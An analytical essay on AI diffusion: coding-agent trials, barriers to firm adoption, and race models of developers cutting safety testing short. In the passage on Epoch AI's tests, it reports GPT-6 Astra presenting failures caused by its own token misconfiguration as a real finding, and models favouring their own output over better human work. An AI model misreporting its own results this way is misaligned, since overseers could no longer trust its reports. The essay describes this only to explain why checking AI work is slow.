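Running code shows programmers whether it works, but not how long it would have taken to write by hand. Users may therefore misjudge how much a tool helps them, even in a field where they can check results quickly. Adoption on GitHub was already growing fast during this trial, and some of those early adopters may have been slower with agents without knowing it. However, the trial covered only experts working on familiar code, and beginners may have gained more.

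Use of coding agents spread in 2025 even as developers' opinions of AI tools got worse. In Stack Overflow's survey of developers that year, the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70 to 60 per cent, and 46 per cent didn't trust the output. The most common frustration, which 66 per cent mentioned, was code that was almost right.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower), and the 47 new programmers finished them 4 per cent faster (from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). Both intervals include zero.

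These results probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so the time they reported for a task was unreliable.

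METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Programmers' refusal to give up AI, even for pay, is better evidence of demand for AI than of faster work. METR noticed this reluctance in a trial that began three months before Opus 4.5 came out, so that model can't have been the only cause.

Programmers seem to have some ability to predict when AI will save them time. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made tasks 6 per cent faster overall, but 12 per cent faster when programmers had predicted a large saving. Programmers still claim far larger benefits than those measured. In a METR survey from early 2026, reported by VibecodedThis in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting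 to Worry Researchers*, technical workers said that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Value is different from speed, since an agent can also let someone do a job they would otherwise have skipped, but no one has checked these estimates against a trial.

### Thresholds, and how far they apply elsewhere

Coding agents show how a modest gain in reliability can make a tool worth using. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the whole task. With an agent that succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the task takes 63 minutes on average, so the programmer would be better off without it. With one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the average falls to 54 minutes.

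Adoption can therefore speed up without a sudden leap in capability. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete by itself doubles every seven months, and later estimates are closer to four months. A model released during this steady progress may be the first worth using for many common tasks. But programmers differ in their tasks and in how long they take to check code, so models should become worth using for them at different times, as in threshold models of diffusion. Total adoption would accelerate sharply only if many programmers reached that point at about the same time, or persuaded each other once a few had started.

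METR's two trials fit this account, since the same ten programmers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. But in the first trial people were happy to use a tool that slowed them down. The threshold for adoption may be when an agent seems worth using, which can come well before it saves any time.

This threshold is easier to reach in programming than in other work because an agent can run a program's tests, read the error messages and try again before anyone sees the result. If it still makes a mistake, the programmer can return to the previous version. Programmers can also install an agent themselves and are used to learning new tools.

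Programmers' choice of language suggests that quick feedback matters. Rust was twice as common among the new projects with agents as among the older ones, while Java was less than a quarter as common. Rust's compiler catches many errors before a program runs, and Robbes and colleagues point out that these checks give agents detailed feedback. Fashion may explain part of the change, but some programmers seem to choose a language in which agents work well.

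People in other jobs can't always rearrange their work this way. A head teacher can check an AI-written timetable for clashes, but won't know whether it suits the pupils until after the term has started. A better model may produce a better timetable without shortening that wait.

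## Why people and firms do not use what models can already do

Programmers have given much of their work to agents, but most people and firms use language models for much less than they can do. OpenAI has called this gap a "capability overhang". The company sells AI, so it has an interest in treating the gap as a problem. Part of the gap is harmless, because simple tasks such as converting ounces into grams don't require the most capable model.

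The gap has four main causes:

- An older model already serves the user's tasks, so a newer one makes no difference.
- The model is not reliable enough. It can do the task, but it fails too often or its mistakes are too hard to spot.
- The firm would have to reorganise the surrounding work before the model saved it much.
- People distrust the tool, or someone with authority over them forbids it.

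Unreliability is the only barrier to adoption that a better model removes directly. Greater reliability doesn't help with tasks that an older model already handles well, although it may lead people to try new tasks. A better model can also do some of the reorganising that adoption requires, and it can reduce distrust among people who object to AI's mistakes, but it can't remove a ban imposed for other reasons.

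The causes also overlap. Suppose a hospital has 100 kinds of clerical task that a model could do. Unreliability alone holds back 20 of them, hospital rules alone hold back 30, and both hold back the other 50. Making the model perfectly reliable would let the hospital use it for 20 of the tasks, changing only the rules would allow 30, and doing both would allow all 100.

### What British firms report

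The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 British businesses by telephone between January and April 2026, then interviewed 50 of them at greater length. The share of businesses using AI had doubled from 16 to 32 per cent since a similar government survey in early 2025, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Yet few firms rated AI as critical, and most had seen no immediate effect on their costs.

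*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that most firms had no plans to adopt AI, mainly because they had not identified a need for it and had limited skills. Firms that mentioned ethical concerns gave them the most weight.

"No identified need" can mean that a chatbot would add little, as may be true for a roofer with a full order book. It can also mean that the person doesn't know what current models can do, as may be true for a manager who last tried one in 2023. A better model helps that manager only if someone shows it to them.

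Among British firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026, according to the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency. Over the same period, the average number of AI technologies used by firms using AI rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Just 10 per cent of the firms using AI said they used it extensively.

Firms that already used AI could have added more technologies than the small rise in the average suggests. If they had gone from 1.4 technologies in 2023 to 2, and all the newcomers had started at 1.4, the average would still be only 1.6. Better models may also hold the average down, because one model can now read text, interpret images and analyse data, which once took separate tools. The figure for extensive use measures depth more directly, but ONS has only just started asking that question, so there is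 no trend yet.

Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers to adopting AI that firms reported to ONS in June 2026, affecting about 18 per cent of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected between 7 and 14 per cent, depending on firm size. Firms mentioned regulation and employees' concerns less often. Another 41 per cent said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Some of those firms already use AI, and others may have met no obstacle because they did not want to adopt it.

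### Tasks that need no better model

Most people use AI for tasks on which newer models have little room to improve. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a poll of Americans in which 58 per cent of AI users had looked up information with it in the past week, 32 per cent had used it for help with writing, and 30 per cent had used it for advice. Only 18 per cent had used it for technical tasks, the kind that developers' best-known tests measure.

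Regular use of AI tools barely rose in the second half of 2025, although models improved and OpenAI released GPT-5 between July and November. The share of respondents who said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week was 36.5 per cent in June and July, 37.0 per cent later in the summer and 38.9 per cent in November.

This is weaker evidence of a standstill than it looks. The longer series from Bick and colleagues rose by about two and a half percentage points a quarter, which would come to nearly four points over the same months. Epoch AI found a rise of 2.4 points, and sampling error could account for the difference. The wording of the question also affected the results more than five months of progress in AI did. When the pollsters asked about particular tools, 59.8 per cent of men and 54.4 per cent of women said they had used at least one in the past week.

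People who already use AI may respond to better models by using them more. In November 2025 ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in its app, only 6 per cent more than in March. Gemini's users spent about 11 minutes, roughly 120 per cent more. Either better models or Google's distribution could explain Gemini's increase, as with its gains in market share.

Newer releases also have limited appeal for everyday tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for long or difficult work but expects it to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5, to any noticeable degree, for "a thousand household uses". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many business tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Its test of frontier models excluded real estate in order to focus on industries where such models matter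 most.

Ingham reports that 45 per cent of British property firms use AI, the second-highest rate of any sector. An estate agent who needs descriptions of 30 flats can get them from a cheap or free model. An industry can therefore adopt AI quickly while gaining little from each new frontier release.

For these users, the gap between capability and use will widen with every release, but this isn't a sign of a problem. Cheaper models or products that suggest new tasks could still increase their use.

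### Work that is good enough to help but not to hand over

Users want models to be more reliable than they are. Epoch AI measured this shortfall by giving models its own staff's work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, so a score of 100 per cent meant Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

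The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, even though it had many examples to follow.

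One failure shows why checking takes so long. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't look at the settings could easily believe it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Such weaknesses are probably also harder to catch.

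In the second round, which tested newer models in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

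If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's update reduced the remaining shortfall by about half in a month, from 35 points to 18, while OpenAI's produced no reduction. Buyers can't see such a difference in a general capability score, so a firm may have to test a model on its own work before deciding whether to adopt it.

The test exaggerates the gap in some ways. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and excluding tasks that models can already do makes them look less capable than they are. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still save its author an afternoon. But the tasks come from an organisation whose staff understand AI unusually well, so an ordinary firm may get worse results from the same models.

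Small gains in reliability can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long job without a mistake. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it does so 82 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, so an agent that corrects its own mistakes would do better.

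### Work arranged around people

Even a perfectly reliable model may save little if it does only a small part of a longer process. If W is the time a process takes that AI can't shorten, A is the time spent on the part it can do, and k is how many times faster it does that part, the whole process takes

T = W + A/k

Suppose an insurer takes 20 working days to settle a claim. Staff spend two of those days reading and writing, and the other 18 waiting for a surveyor, a garage and a manager's approval. A model that reads and writes ten times faster cuts the total to 18.2 days. An instant model would save only another 0.2 days, so further progress in AI would barely help this insurer. If eight of the waiting days are for the manager's approval, dropping that step for small claims would let the insurer settle them in 10.2 days with the first model.

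Evidence from Britain suggests that the ability to reorganise matters. *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) uses a large official survey from 2023 that scores firms on management practices such as setting targets, reviewing performance and promoting on merit. About 10 per cent of firms used AI, and the rate was generally higher among those with better scores. But firms that used AI were no more productive than the others. The survey is too old to provide much evidence about today's models, and it can't show whether good management causes adoption.

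Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, analysed an early 2026 survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms. More than half used AI, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and about one in ten had a system built for its own operations. Roughly a fifth of the firms with tailored systems said AI had led them to cut staff, compared with 3 per cent of those with only general tools.

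Both groups could buy access to much the same models, so the difference probably comes from how much each firm had changed its work. But a firm that already wanted to cut staff may have commissioned a tailored system to do so. The finding also rests on few cases, since a tenth of 700 firms is 70, and a fifth of those is 14.

Most firms have not spent enough on AI to reorganise much. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives about their firms' total AI spending, including training, hardware and technical support. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. For one employee, $200 buys ten months of a $20-a-month subscription and leaves nothing for redesigning the job. So it is unsurprising that nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that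 AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

### Distrust and bans

Some institutions reject AI for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

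If a school worries that pupils will let a chatbot do their thinking, a more capable chatbot gives it more reason to worry. The chatbot writes more convincing essays, so pupils get less practice and teachers are less likely to notice. Better instruction-following could help if it made a model reliably give hints and withhold answers, but the school would have to trust pupils to use that version.

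Official rules are also a poor guide to what people do. Of the AI users in Epoch AI's poll, 36 per cent had used it for work in the past week, but only 18 per cent said their employer provided a chatbot. Epoch AI concludes that many workers use free tools or their own subscriptions. Another 18 per cent weren't sure whether their employer provided one. If all of those employers did, the two figures would match, but workers who don't know about a company chatbot are unlikely to be using it.

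Public unease about AI is widespread. An AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Many people who are uneasy about the pace of AI use it anyway. If chatbot use has not fallen below the 49 per cent of adults that Pew found in February, at least 13 per cent both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast, because the 49 per cent and the 64 per cent who think it is moving too fast add up to 113 per cent. The true overlap is probably much larger. Thinking AI is moving too fast is therefore weak evidence that someone refuses to use it. Such opinions could still slow adoption by encouraging politicians and school boards to restrict AI, and faster progress is unlikely to reassure the people who hold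 them.

Distrust also affects small businesses. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a survey of 1,320 small British firms in which cost, skills and trust held back adoption. Only 21 per cent used AI regularly, and 6 per cent had made it part of daily work across the business. More reliable models should reduce distrust that comes from bad answers, but they can't resolve a firm's concerns about putting its customers' details on another company's computers.

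### The case for slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such obstacles will keep AI's effects on the economy gradual. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but think its main effects will take decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Each happens at its own speed, so rapid improvement in models does not bring equally rapid change at work.

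One obstacle is that much of what a job requires isn't written down. Developers have to learn it by trying their products in real workplaces, where mistakes can have serious consequences and experiments take time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

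Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. When electric motors arrived, factory owners at first gained little by putting one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around the flow of production and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the speed of this kind of adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change, and a better motor would not have sped it up much.

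They also warned against reading too much into early surveys. In 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Bick and colleagues reported 5.2 per cent for early 2026, about one and a half times the top of that range, so AI use at work has grown faster than the early figures might have suggested.

### What agents could change

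The strongest reply is that an AI agent can do part of the work of fitting itself into a firm, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory. Connecting a new tool to an old customer database used to require a programmer. An agent that operates a computer can use the same screens as the staff, so the firm may not need to change the database. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records, install and test software, and deal with problems that appear on the screen.

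Better instruction-following reduces the expertise needed to use AI, because users no longer need the careful prompts that GPT-3 required. A current model can usually work from a note like one a manager would leave for a colleague. If lack of expertise is one of the main barriers, as British firms report, each such improvement should let more of them adopt AI without waiting for training courses.

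Epoch AI's experience supports the reply. Once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart, the organisation soon automated part of its daily chart-making. Programmers also adopted AI quickly. But Epoch AI specialises in studying AI, and programming suits agents unusually well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most strongly to hospitals, courts and large companies, where several departments may have to agree before anyone uses a new tool.

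Agents are also not yet reliable enough to do much of the integration alone. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes. Despite this rapid progress, a firm would not let an agent with that success rate change its customer records unsupervised. Better models should make fewer errors, but people will still have to decide who is responsible when a record is wrong, and persuade departments to merge when that is needed.

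Small firms in Britain did not catch up with large ones in using AI as models improved. Poquiz and Nguyen found that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from less than 20 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2025, while use among firms with fewer than 50 reached only 26 per cent. If ease of use were the main barrier, the firms with the least expertise should have been catching up. Large firms may simply have had more tasks for AI, or more money to try it.

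Once small firms adopt AI, though, they seem to use it more extensively. The ONS found that 28 per cent of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI in June 2026, compared with 49 per cent of those with at least 250. Among the firms using AI, 17 per cent of the smallest used it extensively, compared with 9 per cent of the largest. Large firms were more often unsure how much they used it, which may account for some of the difference. The difference is also what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since the owner of a six-person firm can quickly change how everyone works.

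The evidence so far fits the reply better on how widely AI is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account better on how much it has changed the way firms work. British firms doubled their use of AI in a year. ONS found that 55 per cent of workers used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with 35 per cent of firms with at least ten employees. These workers did not wait for institutions to change. But a worker who drafts letters with a free chatbot leaves the firm's procedures as they were, and few firms have rebuilt their procedures around AI.

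## The argument that commercial incentives favour speed over safety

Most firms change slowly, but the customers who spend the most on AI can switch models within weeks. A developer that spends an extra month testing a new model may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. The argument that competition leads to too little safety work has four premises:

1. Buyers reward qualities they can see, such as capability and willingness to do what they ask.
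2. They can't see much of the risk that a model creates, or they don't bear it.
3. Safety work costs time or money, or makes the model less useful.
4. A developer that delays a release loses revenue to its rivals.

If all four are true, developers do less safety work than would be best for everyone, including people who never use AI.

Buyers may ignore a risk because of hidden quality or externalities. Hidden quality is any feature of a product that buyers can't check for themselves. A hospital can see how well a model summarises patients' notes, but not whether a stranger could trick it into revealing them. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 cars. The fault could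 have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers.

Publishing test results could reveal a hidden fault, but it wouldn't make buyers pay to protect strangers. Even developers may not know how risky their models are, because they can't fully explain how a neural network reaches its decisions or test every possible input.

### A game with two developers

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each have a new model almost ready. If they release at the same time, each earns $50 million. Either can cut its testing short and release first, taking $10 million of revenue from its rival. An accident costs the developer that caused it $50 million. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent after full testing and 10 per cent after short testing. The table shows what each developer can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

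| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 49, B 49 | A 39, B 55 |
| **A cuts testing short** | A 55, B 39 | A 45, B 45 |

If B tests fully, A earns 55 by cutting its testing short and 49 by testing fully. If B cuts its testing short, A earns 45 by doing the same and 39 by testing fully. Whatever B does, A therefore earns 6 more by cutting its own testing short, and the same is true for B. They end up with 45 each, although each would have earned 49 if both had tested fully.

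Let g be the revenue a developer gains by releasing first, and L the cost of an accident to the developer. Cutting testing short brings in g but raises expected accident costs by 0.08L, so it pays whenever g exceeds 0.08L. Both developers would test fully if g fell below 4 with L at 50, or if L rose above 125 with g at 10.

An accident may also harm outsiders. If each accident costs outsiders $500 million and the developers pay none of it, the table and the developers' choices stay the same. But the expected harm to outsiders is $20 million when both developers test fully and $100 million when both cut testing short. The combined total for developers and outsiders falls from a gain of $78 million to a loss of $10 million. If the developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, L would be 550, and cutting testing short would cost each developer an expected $44 million to gain $10 million.

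Both developers would benefit from a rule that made them test fully, since each would earn 4 more. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a public policy professor who models AI races, suggests in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this may be one reason AI companies ask for regulation. But if accidents cost the developers nothing, each would earn 50 with or without the rule and have no commercial reason to want it. Developers are therefore least likely to ask for rules against harm that falls entirely on other people.

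The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets where a product is expensive to develop, cheap to supply to one more customer, and more valuable the more people use it. It finds these conditions in AI, but notes that nobody had directly studied how much AI developers invest in safety.

### When developers can trust each other

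Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe AI safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They assume that a developer tests fully if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that its rival will test fully. The developer earns a if both test fully, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does.

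Trust doesn't help in the game above, because a developer earns $6 million more by cutting testing short even if it is certain that its rival will test fully. Trust matters if testing fully brings in new business when both developers do it. If cautious customers such as hospitals would then pay each developer an extra $10 million, a would rise to 59, and each developer would test fully if it thought its rival was more than 60 per cent likely to do so.

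Cooperation is also easier when developers face the same choice repeatedly, as they do with each new model. If A cuts its testing short and B responds by doing the same on every later release, A gains 6 once and then loses 4 each time. After two more releases, A is worse off than if it had kept testing. The threat of retaliation works only if B can tell what A did and neither knows which release will be the last.

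Askell and colleagues model companies as caring only about profit, but consider this a worst case. Staff and managers also want to avoid hurting people, which is nearly always a reason to do more safety work.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race is more extreme than the game, because only one team can win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

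A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

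s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2. With μ at 2, the capability gap between teams can be up to twice the advantage a team would gain by skipping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

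In this model, adding teams generally makes disaster more likely, but can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, drops from 60 to 20 per cent.

Information makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies this result by finding that states may also learn that they are far apart in capability and compete less. According to a summary by two of its authors, openness about capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

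The assumption of a single winner doesn't fit today's market, where developers release models every few months and several of them have large sales. Askell and colleagues call this kind of competition a perpetual race. No single release decides the outcome, but developers still have a reason to hurry if being ahead is worth enough.

### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Researchers disagree about whether commercial incentives favour speed over safety, with one economist on both sides. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the most reckless developer alone determines the chance of catastrophe. In this model, a more cautious developer would lower its chance of winning without reducing that risk, so all developers end up equally reckless.

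The advantage of being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. It falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest with many rivals. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, two developers are therefore more dangerous than one or any larger number.

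*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), however, presents a model in which each additional firm makes the race riskier. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and competition shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

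In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from competition and how much from the externality. In the main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

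Removing the contest for the commercial prize first closes more than 90 per cent of this gap in risk. But the two causes of the gap make each other worse, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a scenario where the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. If only one developer slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all developers.

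Gan took the developers' assumed racing speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made competition strong enough to explain that speed. The calculation therefore doesn't measure how strong competition is. If real developers would go more slowly than the scenario assumes, competition would explain less of the danger.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real open releases come with a delay and leave some research private, so they would have a weaker effect.

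### When danger restrains developers

Competition doesn't always produce a race, because a developer can't earn money after a disaster destroys its business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

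When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to pace themselves. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

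The firms in this model count only their own losses, so the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the developers in business would restrain them much less.

Competition can even make developers too slow to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that can release a new technology now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger market share, but waiting lets a firm see whether its rival's similar technology causes harm. If there is a moderate chance that the technology is unsafe, each firm may wait for the other to try it, even though their combined profits would be highest if both released immediately. If the chance is lower, they may rush out products that they would have done better to test.

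Choi and colleagues also show that making a developer pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as the developer earns, a developer without rivals makes the best choice for society when it pays for half the harm.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra money, time or usefulness a developer gives up by deploying a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. The argument assumes that this tax is positive. If it were zero or negative, a developer could deploy the safe system and compete without giving anything up.

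Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into equations for developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety, A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing power. Safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster. θ measures the tax, and when it is higher, better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

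Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster start at 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance of safety. If the developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, the chance of safety rises to 85 per cent when θ is 0, stays at 80 per cent when θ is 1, and falls to 74 per cent when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers safer only when θ is below α/β. They checked this by solving the equations for many sets of values but did not prove it for every case.

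Helping a careful developer can also backfire, because a small subsidy may lead its rival to cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy puts the developer far enough ahead to win and still spend heavily on safety.

Experience with RLHF suggests the safety tax is sometimes small or negative. Human raters dislike answers that are offensive or ignore the request, so training on their preferences can remove some harmful behaviour and make a model more useful. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve with size in similar ways. Buyers of driverless cars also want performance and safety, so an unsafe car would sell badly.

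These gains mainly concern faults that appear in ordinary answers. A rater is unlikely to see a fault that appears once in ten million conversations, and may prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. Better instruction-following also makes a model more useful to a fraudster. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block some from vaccine researchers, and testing takes time even if the safeguards don't make the model less useful. Preventing rare, large harms to outsiders therefore probably still makes a model less useful or delays its release.

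### Business buyers who pay for reliability

Large business customers have good reason to care about errors, and they supply much of the revenue developers compete for. The LessWrong post *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that customers complain about unreliable models and that this pushes developers to fix them, but argues against depending on this pressure.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this pressure for one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model even if nobody blames the provider. Agencies can also train the model further on their own data, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

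The provider may still invest too little, because it has to share the benefit with its customers. If extra training would save the agencies $10 million and bargaining gives the provider half of that, it won't spend $6 million on the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would gain $4 million. Legal minimum standards raise investment in Tsoy's model, but very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

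Business buyers can therefore partly overcome the hidden-quality problem by running their own tests, complaining about failures and paying for improvements, especially when mistakes hurt them quickly. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and this reasoning wouldn't apply to most of them. A travel agency loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model to design a computer virus, so it has no commercial reason to pay for a safeguard against this.

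### Liability, reputation and insurance

The drug industry shows that strong competition need not lead to unsafe products. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, but regulators require extensive tests, and patients and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record. Courts can also make developers pay for harm to outsiders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI lacks comparable approval rules for most uses, that liability law is underdeveloped, and that customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

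Liability works best when a victim can identify both the harm and who caused it. That may be possible when a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, but it is much harder when many models gradually reduce people's trust in what they read online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

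The largest harms create a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. The most its owners can lose is the company itself, so their expected loss is only $100 million. They would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although it would be well worth the money to society.

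Insurance could help, since an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier developers carry insurance against catastrophes, and predicts that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before anything went wrong. But Askell and colleagues point out that some harms could be too large even for insurers to cover.

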